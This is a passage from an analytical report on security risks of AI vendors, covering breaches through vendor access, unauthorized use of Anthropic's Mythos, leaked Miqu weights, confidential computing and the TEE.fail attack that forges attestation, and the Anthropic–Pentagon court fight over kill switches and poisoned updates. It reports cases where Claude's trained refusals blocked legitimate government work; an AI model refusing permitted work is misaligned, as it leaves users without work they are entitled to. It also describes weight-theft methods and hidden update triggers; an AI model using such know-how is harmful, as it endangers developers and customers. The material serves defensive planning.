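Trusted connections caused security problems at industrial plants long before AI vendors existed. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer was a program that copied itself between machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the incident that August in an information notice, *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection*.

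Slammer infected a contractor's network and crossed a dedicated line into the company's business network. The line joined that network behind the plant's firewall, which would have blocked the traffic that the worm used to spread. The worm then moved from the business network to the plant's own, where it reached a server without the patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

Slammer sent out copies of itself so fast that the plant's computers could no longer communicate with each other, though it did not steal or delete anything. At 4.50 pm the operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a panel that summarises the reactor's condition, for nearly five hours. The plant process computer failed 23 minutes later and was out for just over six hours. Analogue instruments kept working and the reactor had been shut down for almost a year, so the public was in no danger. Operators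 would have needed the panel much more during an emergency at an operating plant.

The Davis-Besse network accepted all traffic from the contractor's connection, so the worm got in without anyone stealing a password or choosing the plant as a target. The closest equivalents in the bank's inventory are the firewall opening to the core banking system and the engineers' remote access. Accounts with fewer permissions would not have stopped a worm on either one.

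### The grid rule on vendor sessions

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the power grid, which a federal regulator approves. Since October 2020, its standard CIP-005 has required utilities to have ways to identify and disable active vendor remote-access sessions. The rule covers both sessions controlled by a person and automated connections between computers. It applies to grid systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

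A later version, in force since October 2022, added the systems that control electronic and physical access to that equipment. Utilities must be able to end a vendor's connection to these systems and control whether the vendor can reconnect. Controlling reconnection makes sense because a thief with a working password can sign back in after someone ends the session.

CIP-005 is not a direct response to Slammer, since nuclear plants follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own cybersecurity rules for their safety systems, and the grid regulator asked for vendor controls only in 2016. The rule is still well suited to cases of stolen credentials, because a utility can end a session without first working out whether the user is the real engineer. However, it sets no time limit for ending a session, so a utility could comply with a method that takes an hour, while copying a bucket of files may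 take minutes.

No equivalent rule requires a bank or a ride-hailing company to list its AI vendor's active sessions, but either could adopt the two requirements voluntarily. Connections between computers deserve particular attention. The key stolen in Cursor's case was for this kind of connection, so a list of signed-in engineers would not have included it.

### How common these breaches are

The 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, published by the telecoms company Verizon, found third-party involvement in 30 per cent of 12,195 breaches, up from 15 per cent in the previous edition. This is the most widely cited figure, but the data stops in October 2024, two years before the Fireworks breach.

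The share of breaches that began with stolen vendor credentials must be smaller than Verizon's 30 per cent. Verizon's category includes breaches in which attackers entered through a vendor's connection, stole data from a vendor's own systems, or exploited a flaw in software that another company made. A firm that forgot to patch a purchased file-transfer program would therefore count, even if the supplier had never had an account at the firm. However, the Fireworks case suggests that one theft of vendor credentials can lead to several breaches at once.

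### Controls that would have broken each chain

Keys with narrower access would have reduced the losses at Uber and Cursor, but would not have prevented the thefts. Uber's credentials opened only one storage environment. If Uber had deleted each licence image once Fireworks had finished with it, the attacker would have found only the current batch there. Cursor could have done the same with its traces from 2025. Keys that expire after a week also help, because thieves sometimes collect keys long before they use them.

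Network limits come closer to stopping the theft itself. The customer's storage accepts the vendor's key only from addresses that the vendor has listed, so a stolen copy is useless on the thief's computer. Each refused attempt also gives the customer the alarm that Uber lacked, because a genuine key used from an unlisted address is a strong sign of theft. Cursor expanded such limits after the breach, where its service providers allowed them. The limits fail when the attacker works from inside the vendor, as in the second Fireworks intrusion. They also require the vendor to have stable addresses, which a company that rents machines from several clouds may not have.

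Redaction would have ended Cursor's chain at the second step. Before sharing a trace, the customer runs a scanner that replaces strings that look like keys with placeholders. Scanners detect large services' standard key formats quite reliably, but they can miss a password typed in an ordinary sentence, which is also the risk in Notion's transcripts. If a scan finds a live credential, the customer should replace it as well as redact it, since other copies may exist. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked in code on GitHub.

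The remedy at Davis-Besse was to route the contractor's line through the firewall and separate the plant's network from the business network. The bank's connections should be protected in the same way. The firewall opening for the claims agent should allow only payment queries, so that a worm on one of the project's servers cannot use it.

Even with these precautions, someone will eventually have to cut the vendor off in a hurry. Notion did it overnight. Cursor disabled many more services than the evidence required, and some of its features stopped working for a time. The bank can rehearse on a quiet Sunday to find out what would break. Its staff disable the six engineers' accounts, the remote access, the pipelines' keys and the link to the vendor's model, and note how long each takes and what fails. The claims agent will stop, so handlers need a way to process urgent fraud claims by hand.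 The staff should also practise replacing every password in the secrets store that the vendor could have read, because in Cursor's case the attacker had moved on to other credentials.

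## Model weights on hardware the developer does not control

A customer can revoke its vendor's access and replace a stolen password so that the thief's copy stops working. A developer can likewise cut off outsiders who use its model without permission, but it cannot cut off someone who has copied the weights. As *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out, that person can also retrain the model to remove its safety measures.

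The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, compares stolen weights with weights that a developer publishes deliberately. The risks are similar, but stolen weights may come without any of the precautions a publisher would take, and thieves have no reputation or business to protect. News reports often use "leak" for both unauthorised use and copying, which makes some incidents sound worse than they were.

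### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. It withheld the model from everyone else because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these companies to strengthen their defences first. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it.

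*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, and that the group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor does evaluation work for Anthropic and that the group got in with this member's credentials. The group's forum is a Discord channel for gathering information on unreleased models, and its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. They used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

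Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its "third-party vendor environments", meaning systems in which a supplier works with Anthropic's models. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. It did not confirm Bloomberg's account of the method.

These accounts omit the contractor's name and the number of users. They also leave unclear whether the member shared the credentials knowingly and when Anthropic ended the group's access. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days after Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

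The most important unknown is which models the contractor's account was approved to use. If it was approved for Mythos, the failure was that other people could use the account. If it was approved only for older models, the system should have checked its permissions and refused access to Mythos, even if someone had correctly guessed the model's location. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known, which fits either explanation.

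David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made an incident like this nearly inevitable. That seems right. He also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, but access by a contractor's employee and some enthusiasts is poor evidence of that.

These accounts contain no indication that anyone copied the weights. Once Anthropic cuts off this access, the group keeps only the answers it has already received. A patient user can train another model to imitate such answers, but this does not reproduce the original model.

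### Leaked weights at Mistral and unfinished models at Fireworks

The French developer Mistral lost control of model weights in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

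Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly" to selected customers. The leaked version was quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and suggested that the poster credit Mistral instead. Other people had already downloaded them, so removal would have achieved little.

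The customer's employee apparently already had the files, so the leak needed no break-in. This may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats theft and leakage as separate routes, could state that there were no confirmed and publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. A developer deciding whether to install a model at a customer's site should consider both, since the loss is the same.

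The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then is the first Fireworks intrusion of October 2026, which reached some customers' unfinished models. An unfinished model normally consists of weights that the training software saved partway through training. Fireworks' notice, as Claims Journal reports it, does not make clear whether the intruder copied these files or only gained access to them. Greig writes that criminals stole "AI-specific data" but does not say that the data included weights.

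Even if the intruder did copy the weights, they would gain mainly the results of the customer's own training, because Fireworks' customers typically adapt open models, whose original weights anyone can download. Frontier developers fear a different loss, the theft of a closed model, whose weights are unpublished. No leading developer has publicly confirmed such a theft, but a careful thief would have no reason to announce one, and a developer could miss one on a machine it cannot monitor.

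### Closed models in customers' buildings

Google sells a regular product, Google Distributed Cloud, whose hardware and software run its cloud services in a customer's own building. In April 2025 Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on this system, and it made them generally available that August. Customers can run the models on an air-gapped version, where Google relies on confidential computing to protect the weights.

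OpenAI's best-known installation is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories were to share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. We can infer little from this installation about the safety of an ordinary one, because a bank's server room, for example, lacks the guards and security-cleared staff of a weapons laboratory.

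Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also sell models that companies can run in their own data centres. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, or standard design, for developers who want to install closed models this way. According to NVIDIA, this lets customers keep sensitive data inside systems they control, depend less on a metered service, and better predict the cost of heavy use.

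### The people who can reach the weights

If the hypothetical bank installs the vendor's model on its own servers without special protection, at least five kinds of staff could access the weights during their ordinary work.

| Person | Ordinary task | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Maintaining the server's operating system | Copying the files, or reading memory while the model runs |
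| Backup administrator | Copying disks every night | A backup that includes the model |
| Integrator's engineer | Connecting the model to the bank's systems | A temporary administrator account on the server |
| Vendor's support engineer | Diagnosing faults | A diagnostic file that contains part of the memory |
| Hardware technician | Replacing disks and memory | A removed disk, or a device attached to the machine |

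Only the support engineer works for the developer. The bank, an integrator or a maintenance firm hires the others, so the developer cannot vet them and may not know who they are unless the contract requires the bank to name them.

Least privilege helps with some of these routes. The integrator's engineer can connect the claims agent to the model without an account on the server that runs it, and the backup administrator can exclude the model's files from backups because the developer can supply them again. It helps less with the host administrator, whose job is to control the whole machine. Ordinary disk encryption protects the weights if a technician takes the disk away, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator can then read them in memory.

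### How long copying takes

The size of the weights gives some protection because a thief needs time to move them over a network. The transfer time in seconds is the size of the weights in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The size is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, so a model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte.

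| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Smaller models are much easier to steal. At 5 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model like Miqu takes up about 44 gigabytes, which takes six minutes to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

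These times are upper bounds for a thief who can use the whole connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that thieves can compress weights before sending them, which shortens the transfer.

The bank can lengthen these times by limiting how much data leaves the model's server, because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If the claims agent receives 10,000 answers a day of 4 kilobytes each, the server sends out 40 megabytes daily. At that rate, copying 1 terabyte of weights would take 68 years. A limit of 400 megabytes a day would leave plenty of room for busy days, and the theft would still take nearly seven years. If the thief first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, it would take about eight months under the same limit.

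The limit has to be on equipment that the server's administrator cannot change, such as a firewall managed by another team. It also does not stop a person from carrying the weights out of the building, since a 1-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket.

### How protected delivery works

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data and code encrypted in memory and hidden from whoever runs the machine. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Attestation is a signed hardware report of what software a machine is running. The developer's system checks this report before releasing any secrets to the machine.

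NVIDIA's design combines the two so that the weights are readable only inside protected memory:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted files to the customer. The decryption key stays in a separate key-release service.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The server's own operating system never has the keys to that memory. The graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's calculations, start in a matching protected mode.
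3. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine. Changing even one byte of the software changes the fingerprint. The processor signs the result with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The key-release service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
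5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The weights also need protection as they move between chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs when a model needs several. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases the session keys that encrypt this traffic only after the attestation succeeds.

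In this arrangement, a host administrator who copies the disk or reads the server's memory gets encrypted data. If an administrator replaced the approved software with a version that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, the fingerprint would change and the key-release service would not send the key. For the same reason, the developer has to approve each genuine update before it can run.

Many companies run software in containers, packages that a program called Kubernetes assigns to servers. NVIDIA has a second version of the design for these companies. The customer's Kubernetes system still controls where and when the model runs, but each group of containers runs inside its own small confidential virtual machine, so the customer's staff can operate the model without being able to read its weights.

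Speed is no longer a strong reason to go without this protection. On NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, it slows most requests to a language model by less than 7 per cent, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it passes between the processor and the GPU. A larger model spends more time calculating, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

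### What each side still has to trust

This hardware lets the developer trust the chip makers instead of the customer's system software and the people who run it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this shift in the similar case of cloud companies. The developer needs the makers to keep their signing keys secret and to have built the protection correctly. *From Models to Services* notes that researchers have long known of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers protected data from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

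The developer must also trust whoever administers the key-release service. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to the approved list can get the key released to any program. The developer would normally run this service itself, but a server on an air-gapped network cannot connect to a service outside it, so the service has to run on the customer's site, where the customer's staff have physical access to it.

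Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of mistakes. If the developer approves a version with a diagnostic function that writes memory to a file, the fingerprint will still match, and an administrator who finds that function may be able to extract the weights.

The customer has a different concern, because it is running a sealed program written by someone else next to its most sensitive data. NVIDIA says the customer controls which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what the system logs. The bank doesn't have to rely on that assurance alone, because it can block every outbound connection from the model's server except the one to the claims agent. It would then be difficult for even a program designed to leak data to send customers' records to the developer.

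Some protected systems keep only one party's data secret. An early research system called Slalom kept a customer's inputs private while an unprotected GPU did the heavy calculation. A layer of a neural network multiplies an input X by a table of weights W. Slalom adds random numbers R to the input, so the GPU receives only X + R. The GPU returns (X + R)W, and the protected processor subtracts RW, which it has calculated in advance, to recover XW. But the GPU still needs W in readable form. As *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) points out, this method hides the input and checks the calculation but doesn't keep the model secret. A developer offered "confidential AI" should therefore ask whether it protects the model's weights or only the customer's inputs.

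NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says its design protects both the developer's model and the customer's data. The design is meant to do both, but it does not address unauthorised use. The developer cannot see the inputs or outputs of an on-premises model, so only the bank could detect an employee sharing an account with an online forum, as the contractor's employee reportedly did with Mythos.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

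The weakest part of this protection is the assumption that nobody tampers with the machine. In October 2025, researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that affects the current server protections from Intel and AMD and, through them, NVIDIA's.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. On the processors they studied, the same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted text. By matching these repetitions, the researchers recovered an Intel machine's secret attestation key, which let them sign false reports. They describe passing NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection.

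This threatens step 4 of the delivery process. The key-release service relies solely on the signed reports. If an attacker can forge them, the service may send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker can read the weights. The researchers did not steal a commercial model this way, and there is no public report of anyone else doing so.

The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They bought parts second-hand and assembled them with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a description of it as a "three-minute attack", though that time presumably excludes preparation.

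In a cloud company's data centre, a customer or remote hacker would struggle to get both physical access and control of the operating system. On the bank's premises, a technician and a host administrator together have both as part of their jobs. On-premises installation is therefore where the developer most needs this protection, but also where it has the least reason to rely on it alone.

Neither Intel nor AMD has promised a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel likewise kept its earlier position on such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with a software update.

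Chip makers assume that whoever houses a server will guard it, so they accept weaker protection against physical attack. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided the repetition problem but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server designs protect up to 1 terabyte, with some loss of security. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a general move towards faster protection with less resistance to physical attack. Cloud companies accept responsibility for guarding the servers and sell confidential computing jointly with the chip makers. When a model runs in the bank's server room, that responsibility falls to the bank, which is one of the parties the developer wanted protection from.

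Chuang and colleagues suggest two precautions that do not require new chips. The key-release service can check that the hardware is in a known, secure place, or it can accept only processors on an approved list. A developer could adapt the approved list for on-premises customers by recording each processor before delivery and sealing the server in a locked, alarmed cabinet. The service would then reject forged reports from a machine bought elsewhere. The list would not help if someone opened the cabinet and attacked an approved processor, so the developer would also need to know promptly about any opening.

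Better hardware may come eventually. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Participants probably would not have listed the module if they thought existing chips were enough. Until such a module exists, developers should follow the rule in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that anyone who claims a device resists physical attack should state which attacks they tested, which they mitigated and which they ruled out of scope.

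### RAND's security levels and developers' commitments

The most common scale for judging weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five levels, each named for the strongest attacker it is likely to stop, and gives each attacker a rough budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget |
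|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The scale does not tell a developer which level to choose. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls its own five levels descriptive. They set out what it would take to stop a given attacker and leave the decision to the organisation. The follow-up deals with the techniques behind a model, which are harder to confine than weights because they also exist in documents and people's heads. Someone with the weights can also learn some of the methods that produced them.

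An on-premises model needs at least level 3, because the host administrators and technicians who work on the server are insiders. A developer also has to apply the scale to every site that holds a copy. If its own data centre meets level 4 and the bank's server room meets level 2, a thief will target the server room. The budgets are only a rough guide, because the TEE.fail equipment would fit an amateur's budget, but most amateurs have neither the skill nor a way into the building.

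Some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public security commitments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, since replaced, required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might be different. But the standard that then applied to Anthropic's most capable models covered only "basic" insider risk, meaning people without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded insiders who had such access or could request it.

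Under that definition, the commitment would not cover the bank's host administrator or an integrator's engineer who could request an account on the model's server. The exclusion was easier to defend for Anthropic's own staff, because Anthropic can interview, train and monitor them. A developer that installs its model at a bank does not choose the bank's administrators, so a commitment with the same exclusion would leave out the people most able to copy the weights.

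## Whether a vendor can change or stop an installed model

A vendor that installs its model on a customer's hardware loses much of its control over the weights, but it may keep some control over how the model behaves, because the customer will want newer versions and only the vendor can make them. The vendor's staff can therefore change what a bank's claims agent does without signing in to the bank's systems, as long as someone installs the new version they send.

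Besides weights, vendors often use this update channel to supply safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and the standing instructions a model receives before each task. These parts are small, so the vendor can change them often and the customer may check them less carefully. If a new filter misclassified descriptions of card fraud as requests to commit it, the claims agent would stop handling many of its cases even though the model was unchanged. Technical support is also part of the channel, because an engineer who comes to fix a fault may get an administrator account that lets her replace any of these parts.

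The customer has to test a new version of a model to find out how its behaviour differs from the old version's. Programmers can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line, but a model consists of billions of numbers, and they can learn little about how its behaviour will change by comparing the old numbers with the new ones.

### Three ways to run a vendor's model

The vendor's power depends mainly on who runs the machine.

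| Arrangement | Who can alter the model | Who can disable it | Who can observe its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted service | The vendor, for all customers at once | The vendor | The vendor, within the limits of its contract and settings |
| Cloud provider runs it for the customer | The provider installs versions that the vendor supplies | The provider, or the vendor by withdrawing the model | The provider, and the vendor if the provider shares records |
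| Isolated installation | The customer's administrators install versions that the vendor supplies | The customer, and the vendor if the model needs its licence or key | The customer |

Hosted customers have the least protection against a sudden change. Their vendor may have to cut them off even if it is willing to keep serving them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that developers in India lost access to them overnight.

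The vendor may be able to stop a model in an isolated installation through mechanisms that neither side thinks of as an off switch. Some software stops when its licence expires. With confidential computing, a developer that runs the key-release service can also stop the model by refusing the decryption key the next time the server restarts. The customer should check for both before relying on the model.

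Restrictions the model learned in training also still apply without a connection to the vendor. If the vendor trained it to refuse a task, it will probably refuse on an isolated server too.

### The Pentagon's claim and Anthropic's sworn answer

These questions came up in court in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from the Department's sensitive systems.

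Emil Michael, an under secretary of the Department, made its technical case in a four-page memorandum. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared hidden biases and backdoors. In a sworn declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

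Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied under oath that this was possible. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him saying that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log in to a Department system to modify or disable a model. According to the order, his declaration also covers these points:

- An installed model does not change on its own, and a new version has to replace it completely.
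- Cloud providers and the Department test each new version before the Department approves it for use.
- Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback.
- Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government later told the court that it now feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

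Michael also cited an incident that bears more on Anthropic's intentions than on its abilities. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

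### What the California court found

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. Her injunction left the Department free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to deployed models. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily interpret. The government offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a weakness Anthropic introduced in an update, and it did not dispute that it controlled when new versions went into use.

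These findings are strong evidence about the Department's installation, but they rest on sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives rather than an independent inspection. The government had every reason to rebut those statements and did not. Lin also accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but she objected that nothing suggested Anthropic would do so. The law she applied covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over contract terms.

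### What the appeals court decided

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). It was reviewing the designation under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Department had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

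One such case probably involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin gave this episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode still shows that a vendor's general safety choices can unintentionally obstruct a customer's legitimate work.

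According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Katsas had said at the hearing in May that it made no real difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need three months later.

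He has a point, because a customer that can reject every update but still needs them depends on its vendor. But the Department can test a new version and refuse it, which it could not do if Anthropic could alter the installed one. The remaining danger is that the tests miss a restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer raised this at the same hearing, warning of "red line" restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of".

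Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. The majority held that motive was irrelevant. The judges disagreed about the meaning of a word in the statute, and both sides could accept Ramasamy's account of the technology. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

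The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the government. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and was reluctant to manage how the Department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin held that even maximum deference could not make up for the lack of any articulable reason to suspect sabotage. A deferential court can uphold an official's judgement about a risk without deciding how likely the harm is, so the September ruling does not show other customers that Claude is unsafe to install.

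On the free-speech claim, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Neither conclusion depends on what Anthropic can do to an installed model.

Thayer (2026), who had supported the government's side in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". His concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to contract terms and trained refusals, which the Department could discover before installation by reading the contract and testing the model.

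On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Department first relied on a false claim about access to deployed models and then relied instead on changes made before each new version. The request still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

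Meanwhile, the Department has been moving to other suppliers, and Constantin reports that it had shifted about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September. In June, a presidential memorandum barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. This gives the government legal recourse against a vendor that breaks the rule, but officials could still approve a version without noticing a harmful change in it.

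### How an ordinary company could settle the question

A bank can answer most of this with its own tests. To check for an off switch, its staff can block every connection to the vendor, restart the server and run the claims agent on test cases for a week. If the agent depends on a licence check or a key from the vendor, it will probably fail at the restart. If the licence is renewed monthly, the test has to run past the renewal date. The bank doesn't need to test a model hosted by the vendor this way, because it will fail as soon as the connection is blocked.

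For updates, the bank needs four controls.

**Signed versions.** The vendor signs the fingerprint of each release with its key, and the bank checks the signature before accepting the files. The check would detect files swapped by someone else during delivery, but it does not protect the bank from the vendor, which can sign a harmful version as easily as a good one.

**Testing before installation.** The bank runs the old and new versions on the same past claims, with the filters and instructions each would use in live use, and examines every claim they decide differently. It should withhold some of these claims from the vendor, whose engineers could otherwise adjust the model to pass the test.

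The number of test cases limits which faults the bank can detect. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of cases at random, the chance that *n* test cases all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 cases, the bank has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one in 1,000, and a 74 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. An agent that receives 10,000 answers a day from the model would encounter the rarer fault about once a day. Random cases are even less likely to reveal a deliberate trigger, such as a particular phrase that changes the model's behaviour. The bank can write extra tests for restrictions it suspects, but no practical number of tests will rule out every hidden one.

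Only a bank employee's account should be able to install a new version, and the installer should accept only files whose fingerprint matches the version the bank tested. The original plan gave the vendor's engineers the release role in week ten, so they could have installed an untested version. These restrictions have to cover filters and standing instructions as well as weights. Urgent security fixes need a shorter set of tests that staff can finish the same day, or someone will install them without approval.

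The bank keeps the last working model so that it can switch back to it, along with the model's filters, instructions and connectors, because an old model may not work with new connectors. Staff should practise switching back before they need to. With a hosted service, the bank cannot keep a copy and can return to an earlier version only while the vendor still offers it, so the contract's continuity terms matter more.

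Restoring an earlier version does not correct decisions that the faulty version has already made. The claims agent should therefore record which versions of the model, filters and instructions it used for each decision, so that handlers can find and reopen the affected claims.

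## Approving and supervising an engineer's session

Even if only bank employees can install new versions of the claims agent, the vendor's engineers will sometimes have to enter the live systems, for example to find out why the agent paid a wrong refund. The bank can give them standing access, which is privileged access that stays on even when nobody is using it, or just-in-time access, which it grants for one approved task and which expires automatically. Just-in-time access gives anyone who steals an engineer's account far fewer hours to use it. It also lets a bank employee question each task before it starts, though that employee may not understand the answers.

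### A controlled session from request to expiry

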